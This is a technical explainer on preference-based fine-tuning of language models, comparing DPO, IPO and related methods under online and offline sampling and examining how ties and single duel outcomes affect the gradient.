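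Wills and colleagues measure how badly a set of preferences fails to fit by squaring the sum of log-odds from their triangle test and averaging over random triangles. They call this average the triangle-curl. They prove that the least excess loss DPO can reach is at most a term for the network's limits, which shrinks as the network grows, plus a term for the triangle-curl, which does not. When the scores and log-odds are bounded, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl.

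Excess loss matters less if the policy still moves in the right direction on each pair. Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as how often the policy has increased the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference. They show that its shortfall from the best possible value is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. In the table the shortfall is zero, because every implied probability is above 1/2. In the cycle where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, DPO with uniform pairs implies a probability of 1/2 for every pair, and its policy stays at the reference. That policy scores 50% on pairs of different responses (ties count half), while a predictor that treats each pair separately could score 67%.

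The two losses can share a stationary point even when preferences are cyclic. Calandriello and colleagues note that for rock-paper-scissors preferences with a uniform reference policy, the uniform policy is both the equilibrium of the regularised game and a stationary point of online DPO.

Pan and colleagues offer a formula for DPO's solution that, they write, does not rely on Bradley–Terry. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of winners and losers in the data, the solution is proportional to

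π_ref(y) ( π_w(y)/π_l(y) )^(1/β).

The derivation assumes that the winner and the loser of a pair are independent. This reintroduces the Bradley–Terry model, because in a pair containing y and y′, the log-odds of y winning equal log( π_w(y)/π_l(y) ) minus the same quantity for y′, which is a difference of per-response rewards. When labels come from comparing two sampled responses, winners and losers usually aren't independent, so the formula is only approximate. In the three-response example at β = 1, with pairs from the reference policy, the formula gives A a probability of 0.775, while the true DPO solution gives 0.8.

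### How the source of the pairs reweights the gradient

Calandriello and colleagues' Lemma F.3 makes the role of μ explicit. Let D(y) be the sum from the stopping condition, the gap between the true and implied average win rates of y. The derivative of the DPO objective with respect to π(y) is

2β · ( μ(y)/π(y) ) · D(y).

A derivative with respect to a probability can mislead, as with the claims of imbalance discussed earlier, so it helps to convert it to the parameters. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times its score vector g(y), so the full gradient is 2β times the sum of μ(y) D(y) g(y) over responses. Written as an average over the policy's own responses, this is

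2β E_{y∼π}[ ( μ(y)/π(y) ) D(y) g(y) ].

In online training, μ equals π, so the ratio is 1. In offline training, the ratio weights each response by how often it appears in the dataset relative to how often the policy produces it. A response that makes up 10% of the dataset and 0.1% of the policy's output gets a weight of 100. If a response is absent from the dataset, its weight is zero, however bad it is and even if it makes up 10% of the policy's output. The data distribution also affects D(y), because it determines which responses y is compared with.

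Zero weights also leave the offline solution undetermined. The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of sampled responses, so dividing all those probabilities by 1,000 and giving the remainder to unsampled responses leaves the loss unchanged. Calandriello and colleagues point out that offline DPO therefore has infinitely many solutions whenever the data omit some responses, including some that almost never produce a response from the dataset. Online sampling would add the unsampled responses to the training data as soon as the policy started to produce them.

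Mixing the two sources within a pair has a different effect. Pan and colleagues study a simplified case in which the winners come from a fixed set of good responses and the losers from the current policy, and conclude that DPO then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. Near the reference policy, this follows from the formulas above. The weight on each pair is close to 1/2, and the score vectors of responses sampled from the policy average to zero, so the losers contribute nothing on average and only β/2 times the winners' average score vector remains. Sampling only the losers online therefore does not turn the DPO gradient into a win-rate gradient.

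### Pairs from a blend of policy and reference

The blend from which IPO-MD draws both responses is a geometric mixture, whose probabilities are proportional to

π(y)^(1−λ) π_ref(y)^λ.

The method is online IPO when λ = 0. When λ = 1, both responses come from the reference policy, and the learner improves against a fixed opponent. This is meant to keep the opponent's responses closer to text on which the preference model is reliable.

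Sampling whole responses from this mixture is impractical, so the implementation mixes the two networks' logits at each token, with weights 1 − λ and λ. Calandriello and colleagues acknowledge that this produces a different distribution over whole responses.

The blend changes what the policy converges to. The fixed-point condition for online IPO still holds, with the blend as the opponent. Calandriello and colleagues show that the blend is then the equilibrium of the original game with τ replaced by τ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.125, the value they found best, the penalty is about 14% stronger. In the three-response example, however, the fixed point does not move, because A's win rate is 0.3 higher than B's and C's against any opponent.

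### Sampling pairs to correct DPO's gradient

DPO and RLHF share an optimum under Bradley–Terry, but sampling from the current policy does not make their gradients parallel on the way there. Write ρ = r(y) − r(y′) for the true reward gap. By the symmetry argument used for self-play, the gradient of reward minus the KL penalty is

½ E[ ( ρ − s )Δ ],

while the online DPO update is

β E[ ( σ(ρ) − σ(s) )Δ ].

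The bracketed terms σ(ρ) − σ(s) and ρ − s always have the same sign, but the logistic function compresses large values. When ρ and s are close, σ(ρ) − σ(s) is about σ′(s)(ρ − s), and the slope σ′(s) falls from 0.25 at s = 0 to 0.105 at s = 2 and 0.007 at s = 5. So DPO gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates widely.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct this by changing which pairs the learner sees. If a pair appears more often in proportion to 1/σ′(s), the slope cancels. The required factor has a convenient form:

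1/σ′(s) = 2 + e^s + e^(−s).

To produce it, the method defines two altered policies, one that multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp( r_π(y) ) and one that multiplies them by exp( −r_π(y) ), where r_π(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) is the implicit reward. Some pairs are two samples from the ordinary policy, and these supply the constant term. The other pairs take one response from each altered policy, and averaging over which response is called y supplies the exponential terms. Feng and colleagues prove that, with the right proportions of the two kinds of pair and a weight on each prompt, the DPO gradient points along the gradient of the true objective, apart from an error of second order in ρ − s.

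The practical version makes two approximations. It mixes the two kinds of pair equally, and it builds the altered policies token by token from logits. One policy uses (1 + β) times the current logits minus β times the reference logits, which moves it slightly further from the reference than the current policy is. The other uses (1 − β) times the current logits plus β times the reference logits, which moves it slightly closer to the reference. Generating a pair takes three forward passes per token position on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling.

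Feng and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using β = 0.1 and a reward model in place of human raters.

| Online DPO with pairs from | Reward | KL from reference | Reward − β KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

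Reward was barely higher than with ordinary sampling, but the policy stayed closer to the reference. In a second setting, which refreshed the pairs once per pass over the prompts, reward rose from −10.16 to −9.80 and the divergence fell from 35.2 to 25.0. The figures have no error bars. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiment satisfied the method's main assumption by design. With human raters, the "true objective" in the theorem might not exist.

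The correction has no effect at the start of training, when π = π_ref and both altered policies equal the current one. At that point DPO's multiplier is p − 1/2, while the reward gradient's is ρ, so the first DPO step follows the win-rate gradient exactly but the expected-reward gradient only roughly. For example, a pair with p = 0.99 gets 4.9 times the weight of a pair with p = 0.6 under DPO, and 11 times the weight under the reward objective.

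### How fast DPO converges under different samplers

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, reach nearly the same sampler from the question of speed. Their analysis assumes one free logit per response, Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. They track the largest remaining error ρ − s over all pairs. After T steps it is at most

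- 0.588^T with uniformly sampled pairs;
- 0.611^(2^T − 1) with a mixture of uniform pairs and pairs tilted by the implicit reward;
- 0.5^(2^T − 1) with a mixture tilted by the true reward.

After five steps these bounds are about 0.07, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Uniform sampling removes a constant fraction of the error at each step. The tilted samplers weight pairs by 1/σ′, which makes the update linear in the error. A suitable learning rate then cancels the linear part and leaves only a term in the square of the error, as in Newton's method. Shi and colleagues also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling cannot remove more than a constant fraction of the error per step, so the separation is not an artifact of the proof.

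Assuming exact gradients is generous, but with gradient noise of scale ε, the tilted samplers still reduce the typical error to 14ε in about log(1/ε) steps, provided ε is below 1/576 and the sampler that uses the implicit reward rejects some extreme pairs. Shi and colleagues leave open whether uniform sampling is provably worse with noisy gradients. Sampling uniformly from all possible texts is also infeasible, and most of them are gibberish, so their practical version starts from a more sensible distribution and mixes logits. It improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one safety dataset and 5.4% on another set of prompts. These gains are useful but less dramatic than the gap between the theoretical rates.

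How fast online DPO learns also depends on whether it has to recover the whole regularised policy or only identify the best response to each prompt. For the whole policy, the known bound on cumulative loss after T rounds grows like log T. For the best response alone, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that cumulative loss stays bounded however long training runs. The result covers DPO that refits to all past comparisons in every round, and it assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a minimum gap between the best response and the rest.

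### Experiments with online losses

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues directly compared online versions of the losses. They used a policy with 770 million parameters to summarise news articles and a preference model with 3 billion parameters to supply the probabilities. PaLM 2 judged the results. They tuned each method separately and ran it with three random seeds.

| Online IPO against | Judge preferred IPO | Standard deviation |
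|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | 2.4 points |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 3.8 points |
| SLiC | 60.8% | 2.5 points |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 3.0 points |
| Policy gradient with a reward model | 79.1% | 1.2 points |

Online IPO clearly beat online DPO, and blending in the reference policy made no detectable difference. These results cover one task and one model that is small by today's standards. They also do not show that the contrastive update made IPO better than Nash-MD-PG. The two methods have the same expected gradient when λ = 0, but the Nash-MD-PG runs sampled opponents from a blend with the reference policy and used a lower learning rate and a much smaller τ (0.008 instead of 1).

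The tuned coefficients are hard to interpret. At τ = 1, the ratio between two responses' probabilities can change by at most a factor of e (about 2.7) at online IPO's stationary point. That seems too small a change for a policy that won 79% of comparisons with a trained baseline. The code may measure log-ratios on a different scale, for instance per token.

Later work with larger models has mostly studied how often to refresh the pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares DPO at several refresh rates with GRPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Semi-online DPO falls between offline and fully online training because it copies the current weights to the generator only every few steps. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPT-4o-judged scores on two tests of general instruction following. The mathematics and instruction results come from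 separate training runs.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh pairs made a large difference, especially for instruction following, while online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, with neither consistently ahead. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step (58.9 on Math500). The same interval was too unstable for instruction following, where 32 steps covered the whole set of prompts. Slightly outdated data can evidently be used in this setting without harm. All the runs started from a single model, and neither this study nor the PILAF experiments included online IPO, so the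 2024 ranking of the two losses remains untested at this scale.

For instruction following, the DPO runs paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group, rather than two plain samples from the policy. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The label was therefore certain (p = 1), and the DPO multiplier was 1 − σ(s), which approaches zero only as s goes to infinity.

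The way the reference policy is updated may help explain why DPO and GRPO performed so similarly on mathematics. DPO's reference could either stay fixed or update along with the generator. If both update at every step, then π = π_ref at each update, every margin is zero, and the DPO update for a correct and an incorrect answer is (β/2)Δ. GRPO with the same two answers moves in the same direction. Updating the reference this way also removes DPO's lasting pull towards the starting model. In the mathematics experiments, however, the fixed reference caused response lengths to collapse, and performance on held-out problems fell with them.

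## When equal preference gives no signal

If a preference model gives a pair a probability p of 1/2, the pair adds nothing to the gradient of the win rate, because each pair contributes Δ(p − 1/2), where Δ is its score difference. This holds for any policy, provided that p is known, the objective has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and the estimator subtracts the baseline of 1/2.

The baseline determines how the total gradient is divided between pairs. Without it, a tie between B and C in the three-response example raises their logits by 0.012 and 0.018 and lowers A's by 0.030. The other pairs change the logits of A, B and C by +0.105, −0.057 and −0.048, so the total is the same as with the baseline. Dropping ties therefore biases the gradient if the estimator has no baseline, but not if it subtracts 1/2.

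In this example, two samples from the starting policy are the same response 38% of the time and are B and C another 12% of the time, so half of all pairs are ties, with p = 1/2. Averaging over only the other half doubles the gradient without changing its direction. When there are many prompts, resampling each one until it gives a pair with p ≠ 1/2 does change the direction, because it gives extra weight to prompts whose responses usually tie.

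### Ties with a reference policy

DPO with a preference probability as its label multiplies Δ by β(p − σ(s)). For a tie this is

β( 1/2 − σ(s) ) = −(β/2) tanh(s/2),

which is zero only at s = 0. If the policy has moved towards y since it left the reference policy, the tie moves it back towards y′, and the reverse. With β = 1 and a margin of 2, the multiplier is −0.38. A win for y at the same margin has a multiplier of only +0.12, so the tie makes an update three times as large in the opposite direction. For online IPO the multiplier is −τh, which also vanishes only when the log-ratio difference is zero.

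In both methods, a tie restores the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy rather than making them equally likely. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) defines the policy's preference as π(y)/(π(y) + π(y′)), so evenly split labels pull the two probabilities together. In the example, where B has probability 0.3 and C has 0.2, DPO would make no update for a tie at the start of training, while the basic form of the Soft Preference Optimization loss would lower B relative to C.

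### Two tied responses that both lose

In the example, B and C both become less likely because each loses to A, although the comparison between them contributes nothing. B's logit falls further because the policy samples B against A more often. This lowers the ratio of B to C, so a DPO tie between them would start to push B back up on the next step.

A tie can also be the only evidence about a response. Suppose a fixed dataset compares A with B, and B with C, but never A with C, and raters like B and C equally. Without the tie, offline DPO with β = 1 and one free logit per response never changes C's logit. It ends with probabilities of 0.741 for A, 0.111 for B and 0.148 for C, which makes C more likely than B. With the tie included, training recovers the correct solution of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. The tie contributes nothing to the first step, but it later lets the preference for A over B affect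 C.

### A zero gradient with no ties

Cyclic preferences, as described earlier, give a zero expected gradient under a uniform policy, although no two different responses are tied. The table shows how the updates to the logits cancel in rock-paper-scissors, where each response always beats one of the others and always loses to the third:

| Pair | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock beats scissors | +1/18 | 0 | −1/18 |
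| Scissors beats paper | 0 | −1/18 | +1/18 |
| Paper beats rock | −1/18 | +1/18 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero gradient is therefore not evidence that raters are indifferent. Changing the policy can distinguish indifference from cyclic preferences. If every pair were tied, every policy would win half its comparisons and the gradient would be zero everywhere. With the cycle, a policy that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% gives paper a win rate of 0.65, so the gradient favours paper.

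The equilibrium at the uniform policy is also fragile. With free logits, a policy slightly away from uniform circles it to first order, and each finite step moves the policy a little further away. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy pulls the policy back toward uniform, so it converges if the steps are small enough.

### Identical responses

When the two responses are the same text, the difference between their score vectors is zero, so no label can produce an update under either DPO or the win rate. A preference model that wrongly favours whichever response comes first therefore does no harm on such pairs. When the responses are different wordings of the same answer, raters may be indifferent between them, but the responses' score vectors differ, so a wrong label would move the policy.

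Identical pairs become more frequent as training succeeds. In the example, the chance of drawing the same response twice rises from 38% at the start to 66% at the optimal policy for β = 1.

### Indifferent raters and divided raters

A preference probability p of 1/2 can mean that raters don't mind which response they get, or that half strongly want a short answer and half strongly want a detailed one. The gradient is the same in both cases because it depends on the raters only through p. If these two answers are the only possible responses, the win rate is the same whether a policy always gives the short one, always gives the detailed one, or mixes the two. More raters would make the estimate of p more accurate but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as a "no preference" option, a rating of how strong the preference is, or a record of which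 rater made which choice.

### Two good responses and two bad ones

Two proofs can tie whether both are correct or both are wrong. A comparison measures only relative quality, so the policy doesn't learn that two tied responses are bad until one of them is compared with a better response.

This can be slow if the policy rarely produces anything better. In the example, the win-rate gradient for A's logit is 0.075 when A has probability 0.5. If A's probability were 0.001, the gradient would be about 0.0003, or 250 times smaller, because nearly all pairs would consist of B and C.

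*Soft Preference Optimization* suggests giving less weight to pairs in which both responses are of low quality, using low probability under the current policy as a sign of low quality. This weight is easy to compute, but a response the policy rarely produces may be excellent. The paper proves that such weights don't change the final solution given unlimited data and a policy that can set each response's probability freely, so in that setting they can affect only the path training takes to it.

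### Discarding ties

DPO training usually leaves out ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples. The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses, and those of Qwen2 kept only the most and least preferred of several samples. As a counterargument, the paper quotes the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who argued in 1967 that a model that doesn't allow for ties wastes part of the data.

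Their experiments show why developers discard ties. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each source sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a DPO model from Pythia-2.8B, then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin on each prompt as tied. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered task performance at nearly every distance from the reference policy, though it also kept the policy closer to the reference.

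However, ordinary DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, even when the scores were almost the same. At the start of training, these pairs get the same weight as pairs with a clear winner. The lower performance is therefore evidence against training on ties as if they were wins, but not against training on them as ties.

### Losses with a separate outcome for ties

Chen and colleagues also tried two losses that assign a probability to a tie. DPO-RK uses Rao and Kupper's model, in which a rater reports a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. DPO-D uses Davidson's model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Both have a parameter that determines how often equally good responses tie, and Chen and colleagues chose its value so that such responses tie half the time.

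The table gives the number that multiplies βΔ for a tied pair. A negative value moves the policy back towards the reference ratio.

| Margin s | DPO, y labelled the winner | DPO, p = 1/2 | DPO-D | DPO-RK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.98 |

At the chosen setting, the DPO-D loss is, apart from a constant, twice the DPO loss with β halved and every tie labelled 1/2. This follows from taking logarithms of the probabilities in Davidson's model, which are σ(s/2)² for a win by y and 2σ(s/2)σ(−s/2) for a tie. DPO can therefore use ties without a new preference model, as long as its labels can be probabilities.

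Separate tie labels don't solve the problem of divided raters either. If half the raters choose y and half choose y′, the average DPO-D update is the same as the update for a unanimous tie. Under DPO-RK, the two updates have the same direction, but the update for a unanimous tie is twice as large.

In the experiments, both losses avoided the drop in performance. They reached about the same task scores as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference policy. On held-out translations they also gave tied pairs much smaller margins:

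| Training, β = 0.1 | Mean margin, clear pairs | Mean margin, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, with tied pairs | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, with tied pairs | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| DPO-D, with tied pairs | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The standard deviations are more informative than the means. DPO trained only on clear pairs gave most tied translations an implied preference probability near 0 or 1. Discarding the ties left their margins unconstrained, so they could grow in either direction.

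### Labels whose weight vanishes at one half

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) objects to the pull that DPO exerts on tied pairs when it uses probabilities as labels. In the paper's view, two equally good responses need no update, and forcing their likelihoods into balance is unnecessary. (What DPO balances is their change from the reference policy, not the likelihoods themselves.) The proposed loss, GDPO, multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 before applying the logistic function, with y as the response that has p of at least 1/2. The update is then

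β( 2p − 1 ) σ( −(2p − 1)s ) Δ.

The GDPO gradient is zero at p = 1/2 whatever the margin, so a tie has no effect at any stage of training. At s = 0 it equals β(p − 1/2)Δ, as in the other methods. For weak preferences, it also stays close to the win-rate gradient later in training. At p = 0.6 and s = 2, the multiplier is 0.08 for GDPO, 0.10 for the win rate and −0.28 for DPO with p as its label. However, GDPO no longer fits the preference probability, because its update on the pair keeps widening the margin as long as p is above 1/2.

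The experiments used PaLM 2-XS as the policy. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the preference probabilities and judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against responses from PaLM 2-L. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks, and its skewed version leaves out the pairs with the most confident labels.

| Dataset | DPO, binary labels | DPO, probabilities as labels | GDPO |
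|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO beat binary DPO by two or three points on each dataset, and its lead over DPO with probabilities as labels was widest where weak preferences were most common. But DPO with probabilities as labels was the best of the three at predicting which response the labelling model would prefer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. The evaluation always took the most likely next token, which rewards a policy for concentrating on good responses, while fitting probabilities keeps the margin from growing past a finite value.

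These results provide little evidence about exact ties. The new datasets were designed to contain many modest preferences, mostly between 0.65 and 0.9, so the gain may come from how GDPO treats probabilities such as 0.7. GDPO also worked best with a larger β than DPO did (0.3 against 0.1 on Plasma Plan), which partly offsets the shrinking effect of the factor 2p − 1.

### Ties inferred from the policy's margin

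*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides the weight of each label between three states: correct, reversed and tied. The tied state covers pairs of good responses, pairs of bad ones, and pairs for which the policy's margin gives too little evidence either way. The method doesn't filter out ambiguous pairs or require raters to mark them. Its average win rate against DPO was 60.5% across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. This figure doesn't isolate the value of ties, because the method also reverses labels that it infers to be wrong.

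Its loss for ties, log(1 + e^|s|), equals the DPO loss when the winner is always the response that the policy has moved away from. The multiplier is therefore at least 1/2 in size even when the margin is tiny, whereas the multiplier for p = 1/2 shrinks to zero as the margin does. The method also compares each margin with a running average and gives the highest tie score to pairs with an average margin. That average may be well above zero once training has widened most margins.

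### Wasted data or regularisation

The case for keeping ties is strongest when they correct an error introduced by training on clear preferences. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study features, such as length, that correlate with quality in the training data but are not part of it. They assume a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, up to a normalising constant, and margins small enough for the logistic function to be nearly linear. Under these assumptions, DPO generally puts weight on the irrelevant features even with unlimited data, either because preferred responses have more of them on average or because these features correlate with the ones that matter.

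Adding pairs of equal quality that differ in an irrelevant feature reduces this weight. The relevant features cancel in such a pair, so the whole margin comes from the irrelevant ones, and the DPO update for a tie shrinks that margin. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about that paper, describes a test in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. Price and star rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality in training.

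| Training data | Same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus 30% ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The improvement with reversed correlations is large, and accuracy on the original distribution did not fall. Both groups with ties had the same amount of extra data, so quantity alone cannot explain the ten-point gap between them. Ties with little contrast still gave a 13-point improvement, which suggests that even small differences helped or that ties had a broader regularising effect.

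A tie's effect is proportional to the margin it corrects, so some ties are more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on clear preferences, then selected the ties with the largest margins, in either direction, under that model. With 500 ties on a version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. On a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. Their formula also predicts that some ties make matters worse, because the model refits its other weights.

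In their summarisation experiment, Chen and colleagues selected the pairs with the smallest margins as ties. They attributed the weaker regularisation on that task to the smaller share of ties, but the selection rule may also have contributed, because those ties had the least to correct.

Ties keep the policy near the reference, as a larger β would, but they restrain only the margins between responses that should have none, rather than every margin. The translation and summarisation results suggest that ties do something a stronger penalty could not. Chen and colleagues compared methods over a range of β and found that, at a given distance from the reference policy, the two tie-aware losses scored higher than DPO on clear pairs alone.

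The opposing view is right that ties are useless for the unpenalised win rate, and it is right about ties that a dataset records as wins. It also has a practical point, since reliable ties are hard to find. In reply to a reader's objection, the post on tie training concedes that the method cannot improve on the judge who declares two responses equal. Most of the evidence comes from ties that researchers constructed or an automatic metric identified. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which builds ties into a reward model, lists the lack of human-annotated datasets with ties as a limitation.

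Forcing raters to pick a winner is riskier than keeping or discarding the tie. When two responses are almost equally good, a small bias towards length or confident wording can decide the choice. The labels then systematically favour longer or more confident responses, and DPO learns this bias from pairs that could have corrected it.

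## Learning from the outcome of a single duel

A developer who asks people to compare responses learns which response won each comparison, but not the preference probability p. The learner therefore has to replace p in the earlier formulas with the duel outcome z, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if y′ wins. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as every outcome is fresh, but makes individual updates much noisier.

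### Replacing the probability with an outcome

The updates for one pair become

- (z − 1/2)Δ for the win rate without a penalty;
- (z − 1/2 − τh)Δ for online IPO;
- β(z − σ(s))Δ for online DPO.

All three are linear in z, and z averages to p over repeated duels. So the average update for a pair is the one a perfect preference model would give.

After a single duel, the win-rate and DPO updates always raise the winner relative to the loser, because the multiplier is positive when z = 1 and negative when z = 0. Online IPO does the same when h lies between −1/(2τ) and 1/(2τ). In the earlier case with p = 0.6 and σ(s) = 0.7, DPO's multiplier is +0.3 when y wins and −0.7 when y loses, which averages −0.1 over many duels.

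When two responses are tied, the win-rate update is zero if the preference probability is known, but a single duel pushes the policy by Δ/2 in a random direction. These pushes average to zero, but the policy still drifts. With free logits and a learning rate of 0.01, each duel between the tied responses changes h by +0.01 or −0.01, so after 10,000 duels h is typically about 1 away from its starting value. Nothing pulls it back unless there is a penalty, whereas DPO pulls the margin toward a target. With β = 1 and the same learning rate, the margin fluctuates around that target with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

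Duel outcomes and probabilities are not interchangeable in methods that are nonlinear in p. For example, the GDPO loss from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reduces to the ordinary DPO loss when the label is 0 or 1. If two responses are equally preferred (p = 1/2), with a margin of 2 and β = 1, GDPO makes no update when given p, but an average update of −0.38Δ when given duel outcomes.

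As shown earlier, GRPO with two rollouts keeps only the sign of p − 1/2 when its rewards are a preference model's probabilities, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the strength of the preference. If the rewards are instead 1 for the winner of a duel and 0 for the loser, the update is (z − 1/2)Δ, and its average is again the win-rate update. The randomness of the outcomes thus preserves the strength of the preference on average.

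### The noise in one duel

For a given pair, z has variance p(1 − p). Using z instead of p therefore adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance of the win-rate update and β²p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance of the DPO update. p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

In the three-response example at the start of training, learning from single duels raises the variance of the two-sided win-rate estimate from 0.014 to 0.069, so the learner needs about five times as many pairs to estimate the gradient equally well. Without a penalty, the two-sided estimate now always has at most half the variance of the one-sided estimate, because the coefficient has the same size for every pair.

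Averaging n duels on one pair estimates the weight p − 1/2 with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The weight equals its standard error when

n = p(1 − p) / (p − 1/2)².

| p | Weight, p − 1/2 | Standard deviation of one outcome | Duels at which weight equals standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2,499 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 99 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
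| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

Even after 99 duels at p = 0.55, the average outcome favours the wrong response about one time in six.

For DPO, the relevant weight is p − σ(s), which shrinks to zero as the policy approaches its target, so late in training almost all of each update is noise. A smaller learning rate makes the policy fluctuate less because it averages over more duels.

### One duel on each of many pairs

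A learner doesn't have to repeat every comparison 99 times. A training step adds up the updates from many pairs, and the errors in their outcomes are independent, so they partly cancel. Write V_pair for the variance that comes from sampling pairs and V_duel for the variance that comes from outcomes. With m pairs and k duels on each, the average update has variance

( V_pair + V_duel/k ) / m.

For a fixed total of mk duels, the variance is smallest at k = 1. In the example, 100 duels on 100 different pairs give a variance of 0.0007, while ten duels on each of ten pairs give 0.0019. Repeated judgements make more sense if generating responses takes a lot of resources. When generating a pair takes the same resources as judging it once, the best choice in this example is about two duels per pair.

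Pooling also depends on shared parameters. If raters prefer concise answers with probability p = 0.55, the evidence is spread over thousands of prompts, and the same parameters affect length in all of them. If each response to each prompt had its own logit, a duel would give no information about other prompts, and each weak preference would need its own repeated comparisons. A large network can learn the common tendency, but it can also memorise individual outcomes.

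### Dueling bandit gradient descent

Learning from single duels is older than language-model alignment. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to tune a search engine from its users' behaviour. Clicks don't give a reliable quality score for one list of results. However, mixing the results of two ranking functions into one list and recording the clicks can show which function a user prefers. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, repeats four steps:

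1. Choose a random direction u, of length 1, in parameter space.
2. Form a challenger by moving the current parameters w a distance δ along u.
3. Compare the two ranking functions on one query.
4. If the challenger wins, move w a distance γ along u. Otherwise leave w where it is.

Yue and Joachims prove that the outcome times the random direction u has the same average as the challenger's win probability times u. By an earlier result, this average points along the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the win probability. The algorithm can therefore follow that gradient without observing the win probability itself. It does not subtract a baseline of 1/2 from the outcome. Doing so would also move it away from losing challengers, but the average would stay the same because u averages to zero.

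Unlike DPO, the algorithm explores by changing the parameters and never differentiates the ranking function. This suits search, where a small change in parameters can suddenly reorder the results. For a language model, a developer can compute the score vector of each response instead of guessing a direction among billions of parameters.

Yue and Joachims prove that total regret, the accumulated shortfall against the best fixed parameters, grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T comparisons. The bound on average regret therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons.

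They also compared learning from outcomes with learning from probabilities, on five synthetic functions of 50 parameters. One method received the win probability P, another received P − 1/2, and a third received only outcomes. All three had very similar average regret, and the method given only outcomes beat the one given P on three of the five functions. The method given P − 1/2 is the more demanding comparison, because a learner that uses P without a baseline moves towards every challenger, including bad ones. The gradient estimates made from probabilities had lower variance in theory, but this made little difference over 100,000 iterations.

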